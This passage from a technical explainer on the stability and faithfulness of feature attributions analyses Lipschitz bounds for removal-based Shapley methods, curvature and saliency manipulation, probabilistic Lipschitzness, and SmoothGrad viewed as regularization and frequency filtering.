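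Sometimes several explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't single one out. The paper gives an example from circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Keeping only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does keeping only B. These two circuits are equally small, but interventions can rule them out. If a researcher forces A on, the real network's output is always on, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Forcing B on rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly under every intervention. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

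Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, face a similar difficulty. The limit to a few features is a form of regularization, and it does not guarantee a meaningful answer. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Srinivas points out that an invertible transformation can completely scramble internal features without changing the model's outputs, which is a reason to expect trouble with such features in general. Srinivas proposes constraining the model during training so that there is less ambiguity for an explanation to resolve.

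Regularization does not fix a mismatch between the quantity computed and the claim made about it. A smoothed logit gradient still depends on the arbitrary function $g$, so it is still a poor guide to the probabilities. The paper's own example uses probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT detected the sentiment of film reviews more accurately than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes measured whether sentiment was readable from the activations, which is weak evidence that BERT had learned to compute it. Regularization can also create a mismatch, as when an engineer damps an influence function heavily and still presents the result as the effect of removing a training example.

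## Bounds that separate the model's share from the method's

A removal-based method works in two stages. It records the model's predictions with various features withheld, then combines those predictions into scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how far the scores can move, with one factor for each stage:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le g(\text{removal}) \cdot h(\text{summary}) \cdot \|x - x'\|$$

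The factor $g$ limits how fast the predictions change as the input moves from $x$ to $x'$. The factor $h$ limits how much the method magnifies those changes when it turns predictions into scores, and it does not depend on the model. The two factors don't fully separate the model's share from the method's, because $g$ depends on both the model and how the method fills in withheld features.

### From predictions to scores

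With two features there are four predictions. Write $v_\varnothing$ for the prediction with both features withheld, $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the predictions when the model knows only one of them, and $v_{12}$ for the full prediction. The Shapley values are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\phi_1\\ \phi_2\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v_\varnothing\\ v_1\\ v_2\\ v_{12}\end{pmatrix}$$

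The other methods that Lin and colleagues studied have the same form, $\phi = Av$, where $v$ lists the predictions for all $2^d$ subsets of features and $A$ is a fixed matrix with one row per feature. Leave-one-out subtracts the prediction without a feature from the full prediction, so with two features its first row is $(0, 0, -1, 1)$. Banzhaf values average the same contributions as Shapley values but give every subset equal weight. With two features, Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal.

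If no prediction changes by more than $\epsilon$, a score can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries in its row. That sum is 2 for every row above, so an attribution with $d$ scores moves by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, which gives $h = 2\sqrt{d}$. Lin and colleagues show that this factor is the same for every linear method whose scores stay between a feature's smallest and largest contribution. In any such method, the positive entries of each row sum to 1 and the negative entries to $-1$. RISE, which averages the predictions made with a feature present and subtracts nothing, has a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

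They also calculated the spectral norm of each matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This norm is useful when we know the total change across all $2^d$ predictions rather than the largest single change.

| Method | Factor $h$ | Spectral norm | Spectral norm for 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $2\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 3.32 |
| Shapley | $2\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.45 |
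| Banzhaf | $2\sqrt{d}$ | $1/2^{d/2-1}$ | 0.06 |
| RISE | $\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{(d+1)/2^d}$ | 0.10 |

The methods differ a great deal by this second measure. Shapley values have the smallest norm among methods that meet the condition on contributions and whose scores add up to the change in the prediction. Banzhaf values have an even smaller norm, but their scores need not add up to that change.

The second measure also shows that the bound from the first can be loose. If each of the $2^d$ predictions changes by at most $\epsilon$, the Euclidean norm of the combined change is at most $2^{d/2}\epsilon$. Multiplying by the Banzhaf norm bounds the change in the attributions by $2\epsilon$, whatever the number of features. With ten features, the bound from $h$ is $6.3\epsilon$. So three of the methods have the same $h$ but may not be equally stable.

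LIME's matrix depends on its settings. Lin and colleagues found that the default weightings make it almost identical to the Banzhaf matrix for 10 to 25 features, while a very narrow weighting turns it into the leave-one-out matrix. Grouping features also lowers the limit, because $d$ then counts groups. Cutting a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 49 square patches lowers $h$ from 56 to 14.

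### Filling in the withheld features

The factor $g$ depends on the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, and for baseline and marginal removal it equals $L$. Baseline removal replaces withheld features with fixed values, and marginal removal draws the replacements from the data independently of the known features. Both methods use the same replacements for $x$ and $x'$, so the two predictions can differ only because the known features differ.

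Conditional removal draws the withheld features from their distribution given the known ones. This is the version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee defined. If the known features move, the likely values of the others move with them, which adds a second term:

$$g = L + 2BM$$

$B$ is the largest absolute value the model can output. $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the withheld features changes as the known ones move. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For Gaussian features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

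$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

Suppose a model has $L = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, and its two Gaussian features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are $1/(1-\rho)$ and $1/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.9$ they are 10 and 0.53, so $M$ is 1.54.

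| Removal | $g$ | Limit on the Shapley values, $g \cdot 2\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Conditional, $\rho = 0.9$ | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Conditional, $\rho = 0.99$ | 10.5 | 29.6 |

The model is the same in every row. The choice of removal alone makes the guarantee up to 21 times weaker.

Most of that gap comes from the proof. When $\rho$ is near 1, the distribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is very narrow, so a small shift leaves little overlap between the old and new distributions. The total variation distance between them is then near its maximum, and multiplying it by $2B$ allows for a change across almost the whole output range. But a smooth model gives similar outputs for the old and new values, because they are close together. Since $x_2$ can be written as $\rho x_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$, where $z$ is independent noise, raising $x_1$ by $t$ raises $x_2$ by $\rho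 t$ for every value of $z$, and the average output changes by at most $L\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\,t$. The true rate is therefore at most 0.67 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.70 at $\rho = 0.99$, instead of 3.6 and 10.5.

Lin and colleagues saw the same slack in a simulation. They fitted a logistic regression to four features, two of them identical, and moved 50 test inputs in random directions. The limit for conditional removal was infinite, but the measured rate was finite. It was still higher than for baseline or marginal removal, and it rose with the correlation.

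With three features, conditional removal can severely magnify small differences. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.98, $x_3$ is $5(x_1 - x_2)$ plus a little noise, and the model returns $x_3/2$. When $x_3$ is withheld, the expected output is $2.5(x_1 - x_2)$. If $x_1$ alone rises by 0.01, the model's output and the baseline Shapley values stay the same, because the model does not use $x_1$, but the conditional Shapley values move by 0.01. If the correlation is 0.9998 and $x_3$ is close to $50(x_1 - x_2)$, they move by 0.1, ten times as far as the input. This is the same kind of ill-conditioning that two nearly identical features caused in the regression. A defender of conditional removal could reply that $x_1 - x_2$ is strong evidence about $x_3$, and that an attribution meant to track evidence should respond to it.

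All of this assumes exact averages over the replacement values. Sampling adds an error that does not shrink as $x'$ approaches $x$, so the change in the scores per unit change in input can be arbitrarily large. For $B = 1$, the formula in Lin and colleagues' paper requires about 74,000 samples to estimate one subset's prediction to within 0.01 with 95% probability, although fewer often suffice in practice. Baseline removal needs no samples. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on a neural network's exact Shapley values, which can be used to check the scores for sampling error. If the limits at two inputs do not overlap, the exact values differ, but this does not show whether the model or the removal method caused the difference.

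### Changing the model instead of the input

Lin and colleagues' second theorem keeps the input fixed and replaces the model $f$ with another model $f'$:

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\| \le h(\text{summary}) \cdot \max |f - f'|$$

The maximum is over all possible inputs for baseline and marginal removal, but only over realistic inputs for conditional removal, so the bound for conditional removal can be much smaller. Conditional removal therefore has the stronger guarantee against changes to the model, although its guarantee against changes to the input is weaker.

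One experiment compared two logistic regressions with weights $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(0, 5, 3, 1)$. When the first two features were always equal, the models agreed on every realistic input. Their conditional Shapley values were nearly the same, while their baseline and marginal values could differ widely. The advantage of conditional removal shrank when the two features were less correlated.

Conditional removal can make attributions more stable to changes in the model but less stable to changes in the input, because it adapts the replacements for removed features to the known features. This keeps the model's inputs realistic, so differences between models on unrealistic inputs have no effect. However, a small change in the known features can alter all the replacements. Baseline removal avoids this by keeping the replacements fixed, but it often queries the model on unrealistic inputs.

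Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, reached a similar conclusion by averaging over the data instead of taking the worst case. For conditional Shapley values, the root-mean-square difference between two models' attributions never exceeds that between their outputs. Marginal Shapley values have no such guarantee when features are strongly dependent. The data may then not determine a unique attribution, as with the family $f_c$, and even when they do, the difference in attributions can be arbitrarily large compared with the difference in outputs.

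One of their examples shows how much scores can differ between models that make almost the same predictions. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a common part with variance 1, and each has its own noise with standard deviation 0.01. The model is $f = 10(x_1 - x_2)$. Its output is typically about 0.14 in size, because the common part cancels. The marginal Shapley values are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, so typical scores are around 10 in size and nearly cancel. A model that always returns zero makes almost the same predictions, but its scores are zero. With less noise and suitably larger weights, the output of $f$ shrinks towards zero while its scores grow without limit.

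The scores of 10 are still correct for that function, whose weights are 10 and $-10$. Miroshnikov and colleagues say the choice of removal method depends on the application. They report the suggestion that conditional values suit scientific questions about the data, while marginal values suit explaining the model itself. Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two forms of implementation invariance. The weak form is Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement. The strong form, which conditional removal satisfies, extends that requirement to models that agree only on realistic inputs.

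The choice of how to remove features matters on ordinary data too. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compared seven removal methods on the same models, including zeros, averages, and marginal and conditional sampling. Even on a common scale, the score distributions from the other methods differed significantly from those for marginal removal.

An upper limit on change cannot guarantee that an attribution will change when it should. Lin and colleagues tested this separately by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Once every layer was random, the removal-based attributions had almost no correlation with the originals, but Integrated Gradients kept a correlation of about 0.5 for a network that predicted wine quality. This may be partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies its result by the distance from the baseline to the input, which stays the same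 when the weights change. Integrated Gradients would score better on a stability test for changing less, even though the network has lost everything it learned.

### Gradients and curvature

The Lipschitz constant limits the size of a gradient but not how fast it changes. For a twice-differentiable model, adding up the second derivatives along the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ gives the exact change:

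$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\,dt$$

If the norm of the Hessian is never more than $K$ along the line, then

$$\|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same result for curved paths, with the path length in place of $\|\delta\|$.

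The ripple example also shows how different the two constants can be. The function $0.0001 \sin(1000x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 and a second derivative of up to 100. A step of about 0.003 can flip its gradient from 0.1 to $-0.1$. With baseline removal, the score of the single feature is $f(x) - f(0)$, which changes by at most 0.1 per unit of input, while the gradient of the same model can change a thousand times as fast.

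Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that hardly visible changes to an image could make its attribution resemble almost any chosen map, while the predicted class stayed the same and the class probabilities barely changed. This worked for six attribution methods. They explained the result geometrically for the gradient. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it greatly changes the gradient's direction while the output stays constant.

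For example, suppose a model with two features outputs the input's distance from the origin. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the inputs with an output of 0.1 form a circle of radius 0.1. Moving the input a distance of 0.1 along this circle doesn't change the output, but it rotates the gradient by one radian, or about 57 degrees.

The theorem in the 2019 paper makes this precise for the normalised gradient $n = \nabla f / \|\nabla f\|$. If $p$ and $q$ lie on the same surface, then

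$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest bending of the surface in the region and $d(p, q)$ is the length of the shortest path between the points along the surface. For the circle, the bending is $1/0.1 = 10$, and $10 \times 0.1$ gives the one radian. On a strongly curved surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the points, so two nearly identical images may be far apart by the distance that matters. The theorem also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length. Where the model is almost flat, a tiny change in the gradient can reverse its direction.

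A ReLU network has flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the bending is infinite. The paper's remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Softplus is close to ReLU when $\beta$ is large, and a smaller $\beta$ rounds off ReLU's kink. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so the bound on the curvature is proportional to $\beta$.

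In the earlier model $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the gradient changed by 100 times the change in the input between $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$. Replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 10$ gives gradients of about $(0.525, 0.475)$ and $(0.475, 0.525)$ at the two points, which reduces the ratio to 5. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is 0.5. But the output at the first point rises from the correct 1.00 to 1.06 for $\beta = 10$ and 1.69 for $\beta = 1$.

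The 2019 paper uses the softplus network only to calculate attributions, while the original network still makes the predictions, so the attributions explain a smoother network than the one in use. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well in the experiments, and lowering $\beta$ restored the original attribution of an altered image. The large change in the map therefore depended on fine detail in the network that smoothing removes. For a single-layer network, the paper proves that the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution, which is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples.

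The 2020 paper bounds the Hessian using the sizes of the weights and the derivatives of the activation function. For a single softplus unit with weight vector $w$, the bound is $\beta\|w\|^2/4$. With more layers, it becomes a sum of products of the layers' norms, which can grow very quickly with depth. This bound is infinite for ReLU networks, but the paper derives another for them that depends only on the weights. These results suggest training networks for low curvature, which the paper then does.

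Limiting how far an attribution can move does not necessarily preserve the ranking of its features, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) treats the robustness of rankings as a separate problem. If an attribution can move by a Euclidean distance of at most $c$, the gap between two scores can change by up to $\sqrt{2}\,c$. With $c = 0.1$, that is about 0.14, so features that score 0.5 and 0.3 will keep their order, but features that score 0.5 and 0.4 may swap.

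### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

A global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place in the model, even if no real input comes near it. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, relaxed the condition. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\|x - x'\|$ holds for at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of the pairs of inputs that lie within a distance $r$ of each other. They define the astuteness of an attribution method in the same way, as the share of such pairs for which

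$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

For Shapley values with withheld features set to zero, they prove that astuteness is at least $1 - \beta$ when $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$. The constant is the same as Lin and colleagues' for baseline removal. The probability $\beta$, which is unrelated to softplus, is at least $\alpha$ and may be larger, because the model must also be smooth on inputs with some features set to zero. They prove a similar result for methods that remove one feature at a time. For RISE, their proof covers only the case where the Lipschitz condition holds for every pair.

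The gain can be large. Suppose a model with four features has a global constant of 100, which gives a limit of 400, because of a steep band that only 1% of nearby pairs cross. If $L = 0.5$ holds for the other 99%, and $\beta$ is close to $\alpha$, the limit is 2 for about 99% of pairs. The remaining 1% have no guarantee, and they may be the cases near a decision boundary that people most want explained.

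Khan and colleagues compared predicted and measured astuteness for four kinds of model on seven datasets. The measured value was always higher, as it should be, but the average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby. The results therefore describe ordinary differences between cases more than imperceptible changes to one case.

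Both groups also made models smoother and measured the effect. Khan and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of a four-layer network during training, and its attributions became more astute. Lin and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that attributions moved less on wine data and on three image datasets. Part of such an effect can come from scale, since smaller weights also shrink the attribution scores. Lin and colleagues partly answer this objection with similar results for the correlation between attributions, which does not depend on scale.

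LIME, a common method, can be unstable on tabular data however smooth the model is, because it has an optional step that sorts each feature into bins. Khan and colleagues point out that inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, while two nearby inputs on either side of a boundary may get completely different ones. If an applicant's income rises from \$49,999 to \$50,001 and crosses a boundary, the explanation can change sharply even if the model's output hardly changes. An engineer can confirm the cause by turning binning off.

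### Using a bound to assign blame

Cases that clear are rare, because the factors divide up the bound, not the observed change. In the worked example with $\rho = 0.9$, the term $2BM$ makes up 86% of $g$. Suppose the model returns $x_1/2$ over the usual range of inputs. If $x_1$ rises by 0.01, the first conditional Shapley value rises by 0.005 and the second stays the same. The model's output also rises by 0.005, so the whole change in the attributions reflects the model's response, even though most of the bound comes from the method.

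A small Lipschitz constant is weak evidence against the method for the same reason. The model in that example has $L = 0.5$, yet the theorem allows its baseline Shapley values to move by 1.4 times the change in the input. If the conditional values move by 1.2 times the change in the input, the model may account for all of that movement. If they move by 3 times the change, the conditional replacements or sampling error must have contributed, because exact baseline values could not move that far.

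This test is informative only when an observed change exceeds the limit set by $L$, and it needs a good value for $L$. Exact Lipschitz constants take a great deal of computation for realistic networks. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives an upper bound quickly, but ten layers with norms of 2 give 1,024, even if the network never responds nearly that strongly. With such a large $L$, almost no observed change would exceed the limit.

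The test does not apply to gradients, because the Hessian bound has no factor for the method. All the curvature in the bound is the network's, so the bound cannot settle the dispute between Ghorbani's and Smilkov's groups over whether that curvature is meaningful.

Lin and colleagues suggest getting tighter bounds by using local constants, specific to a particular input and size of change. Sarpong and Commey describe a related goal, certifying that an attribution will not move beyond a set amount for any small change to the input. Existing methods, which average over random noise, only partly achieve this, and Sarpong and Commey list tight bounds as an open problem.

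## Smoothing as regularization: what it removes and what it distorts

The average that SmoothGrad takes over noisy inputs has an exact meaning. Let $f_\sigma$ be a blurred copy of the model, whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Moving $x$ moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

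$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so it returns the ordinary gradient of a different, smoother model. This holds for ReLU networks because they are continuous and have bounded slopes, but it fails for decision trees because their output jumps. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zero even though the blurred tree has a nonzero slope.

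### What the blur changes

Blurring a wave lowers its height and leaves its frequency alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(\omega(x+\epsilon))\big] = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\,\sin(\omega x)$$

A wave with $\sigma\omega = 0.1$ keeps 99.5% of its height, while one with $\sigma\omega = 3$ keeps about 1%. The fraction kept plays the same role as the filter factor in Tikhonov regularization, but it depends on how fast the model oscillates rather than on how well the data constrain a direction. Blurring leaves a linear model unchanged, so the model $f_{100}$, with gradient $(101, -100)$, keeps that attribution at every noise level. SmoothGrad therefore does not correct for collinear features.

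For small $\sigma$, a Taylor expansion gives the bias, the difference between the blurred gradient and the original one:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla(\Delta f)(x)$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$. The term of order $\sigma$ cancels because the noise is symmetric. A quadratic model has no bias, however strongly it curves, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

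In return, the blurred gradient cannot change too fast. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L}{\sigma}\;\|x-y\|$$

The bound follows from expressing the Hessian of $f_\sigma$ as $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,\nabla f(x+\epsilon)^\top]/\sigma^2$ and noting that the noise in any one direction has mean absolute value $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. It doesn't require the original model's curvature to be bounded, so it covers ReLU networks, for which the Hessian bound is infinite. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, give a bound of the same form for noise added to a network's weights.

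For the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient changes 100 times as much as the input between $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives about $(0.528, 0.472)$ and $(0.472, 0.528)$ at these two points, which lowers the ratio to 5.6. The bound on this ratio is 8.0.

### Errors that more samples remove

SmoothGrad uses a finite number of noisy copies, $n$, so its result differs from $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$ by a random error. The total squared error, measured against the original gradient, has two parts:

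$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 = \|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 + \frac{V}{n}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradient across noisy copies. More samples shrink the second part, but the first stays the same for as long as $\sigma$ does.

Drawing new noise for each input makes attributions differ even between identical inputs, as with sampled Shapley values, and the bound of order $L/\sigma$ does not apply. Reusing the same noise for every input removes that variation. The attribution is then the exact gradient of an average of $n$ shifted copies of the network. This average still has kinks, but each is $1/n$ as large as in the original network.

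Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024) that the maps settled at around 50 to 70 samples but still looked speckled at 100. Extra samples cannot remove speckle that comes from the blurred model itself.

### A ripple and a threshold

Two functions of one variable show why the same smoothing can help or harm. The first, $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$, is a straight line with a ripple. Its slope, $1 + \cos(100x)$, varies between 0 and 2, although the ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. The second, $1/(1+e^{-x/0.01})$, is a threshold whose output rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a few hundredths of a unit.

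| Noise level $\sigma$ | Slope of the line with a ripple | Peak slope of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.9 |

For the ripple, $\sigma = 0.02$ gives $\sigma\omega = 2$, so smoothing keeps a fraction $e^{-2} = 0.135$ of the oscillation. Most users would prefer the smoothed slope, because a slope near 1 describes how the output responds to any change they are likely to make. At the crest, where the true slope is 2, the bias is 0.86. An estimate from 50 samples also has a random error of about 0.10. Using 5,000 samples reduces the random error to about 0.01 but does not change the bias.

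For the threshold, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ removes real sensitivity. Suppose the model approves a loan when $x$ is positive. For an applicant at the threshold, the slope is 25, but SmoothGrad gives 3.9.

Smoothing has moved the missing slope to other inputs. At a distance of 0.1 from the threshold, the true slope is 0.0045 and SmoothGrad returns 2.4. The larger figure could be more useful to an applicant there, because it shows that a decisive threshold is nearby and the ordinary gradient does not. But it doesn't show how far away the threshold is, or that the output barely responds to small changes.

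The blur formula does not distinguish the two functions, but blurring changes their outputs by different amounts. It changes the first function's output by at most 0.01 at any noise level, and the second's by up to 0.34 when $\sigma = 0.1$.

### The noise level as a frequency filter

The slope of a wave with height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ reaches $a\omega$, so differentiation favours fast waves. Blurring suppresses them. Together they give

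$$a\,\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

which is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$ and falls away on both sides. Engineers call this a band-pass filter. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a wave of height 0.01 contributes a slope of 0.05 at frequency 5, 0.30 at frequency 50 and 0.14 at frequency 100. The heights are equal, so these waves matter equally to the output.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses this filter to explain why changing the noise level can produce a contradictory map. For example, the model $0.01\sin(100x_1) + 0.5x_2$ has gradient $(1, 0.5)$ at the origin, so the first feature ranks higher. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.02$ changes the scores to $(0.14, 0.5)$, which reverses the order. Frequency here means how fast the output oscillates as one pixel's brightness changes, which need not be related to fine texture in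 the picture.

Most of their analysis concerns a variant that squares each gradient before averaging. They give it a band-pass filter too, $\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$ with $\omega$ in cycles, but that formula can't hold in general. For a single wave, the average squared slope is

$$\frac{a^2\omega^2}{2}\Big(1 + e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}\cos(2\omega x)\Big)$$

with $\omega$ in radians. This approaches $a^2\omega^2/2$ as the noise grows, whereas the published filter sends it to zero. Squares are never negative, so fast upward and downward slopes cannot cancel. The band-pass account is sound for ordinary SmoothGrad, but the squared variant retains fast ripples.

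### Choosing the noise level

Smilkov and colleagues picked the noise level by eye. They recommended 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which balanced sharpness against structure in their maps, and noted that the best level depends on the image.

Mehrpanah and colleagues instead propose calculating the $\sigma$ at which the filter most resembles the model's own mix of frequencies, as measured by cosine similarity. In practice, they multiply the average squared gradient by $\sigma^{5/2}$, which corrects for the filter's own size, and choose the $\sigma$ at which the product peaks. They can do this for a whole dataset, one image or one pixel. Because they blend the image with noise instead of adding noise to it, part of a peak may come from the image fading. The problem with the squared formula also applies to this procedure.

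In one test, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how far the prediction fell, with a lower score meaning a better ranking. On ImageNet, the calculated level did worse than the usual 10% level (0.187 versus 0.157), although they report that it adapted better to a set of food photographs. The procedure is meant to find the scale that extracts the most information about the model, but they say a person might not find that information relevant.

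Regularization theory has a standard procedure for cases where the noise level is known. The discrepancy principle selects the strongest regularization whose solution still reproduces the data to within the noise. If a matrix $A$ turns the unknown weights into predictions and the measurements $y$ have a total error of $\delta$, it chooses $\lambda$ so that

$$\|Aw_\lambda - y\| = \delta$$

A closer fit would reproduce the noise, and a looser one would discard information. The best step size for numerical differentiation, $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/M}$, also depends on $\delta$.

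A trained network's outputs are exact, so there is no measurement error to use as $\delta$. An engineer can instead set $\delta$ to the largest change in the output that doesn't matter. The counterpart of the discrepancy principle is then to use the largest $\sigma$ for which $|f_\sigma(x) - f(x)| \le \delta$ at every relevant input. With $\delta = 0.01$, this rule correctly separates the two cases. The line with a ripple satisfies the bound at every noise level, while the threshold satisfies it only up to about $\sigma = 0.005$, where its peak slope is still about 24.

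The check must cover a neighbourhood because errors can cancel at a single point. For example, the original and blurred outputs are both 0.5 exactly at the threshold. The result also depends on the chosen tolerance, and the $\sigma = 0.1$ blur would pass with a tolerance of 0.4.

If a sensor's readings have a random error of known size, averaging the model's output over that error gives the expected output, and SmoothGrad with the same $\sigma$ gives the exact slope of that expected output. This would rarely justify the usual settings for photographs, because noise of 10% to 20% means 25 to 51 intensity levels out of 255, far more than the noise in an ordinary well-lit picture.

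An engineer who regards the network as a noisy estimate of some underlying pattern could instead base $\delta$ on the disagreement between retrained networks. Ye and Farnia measured this kind of disagreement by training two networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and comparing each network's 500 highest-scoring pixels. Of all the pixels on either list, 6% were on both for the ordinary gradient and 12% for SmoothGrad with 15% noise. They recommend stability for discovering patterns in the world and fidelity to the original gradient for investigating one network's mistakes.

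### Measuring the gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the explanation gap between a model $f$ and the smoother surrogate $\tilde f$ that an attribution method implicitly explains:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

The gap is zero for the ordinary gradient. For SmoothGrad the surrogate is $f_\sigma$, but nobody has a formula for the surrogate of methods such as Grad-CAM. As a proxy for the gap, the paper therefore reports how far each method shifts a heatmap's average spatial frequency from its value for the ordinary gradient. This average is high for speckled maps and low for smooth ones.

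| | Small ReLU network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency, ordinary gradient | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Shift with SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Shift with Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Shift with Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

These figures are averages over 1,000 images, and their scale is meaningful only for comparisons. SmoothGrad changed the small network's maps a lot but barely changed the transformer's, so it can regularize one model strongly and have almost no effect on another. When the researchers trained the small network with softplus instead of ReLU, the shift with SmoothGrad fell to 0.005.

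A small shift in average frequency is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, because an upside-down heatmap has the same average frequency but marks the wrong pixels. The paper counts this invariance as an advantage. The shift works better as a measure of how much smoothing a method applied.

A different limitation of the original gap is that it counts lost slope whether or not the slope mattered. Blurring the threshold with $\sigma = 0.1$ conceals a real feature of the model and produces a gap of about 12. Removing the ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ is harmless, since the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.001, but it produces a gap about four times as large, about 50 over an interval of length 1.

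### Whether stability costs faithfulness

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that SmoothGrad explanations can lose faithfulness as they become more robust. They argue that this holds for any model, and tests on six attribution methods and four network architectures supported the theory. They also proved that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model provides robust explanations without losing faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing can reduce sensitivity and improve faithfulness at the same time.

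The results conflict only if they concern the same kind of faithfulness and the same amount of smoothing. Ye and Farnia define fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient. Smoothing cannot improve fidelity by this measure, because the original gradient has zero error. They prove that the error is at most proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, and in their experiments it rose steadily with $\sigma$. The bound is linear in $\sigma$ rather than quadratic because their proof does not account for the cancellation that symmetric noise produces.

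Yeh and colleagues judge an attribution by how well it predicts changes in the output. They subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input and define infidelity as

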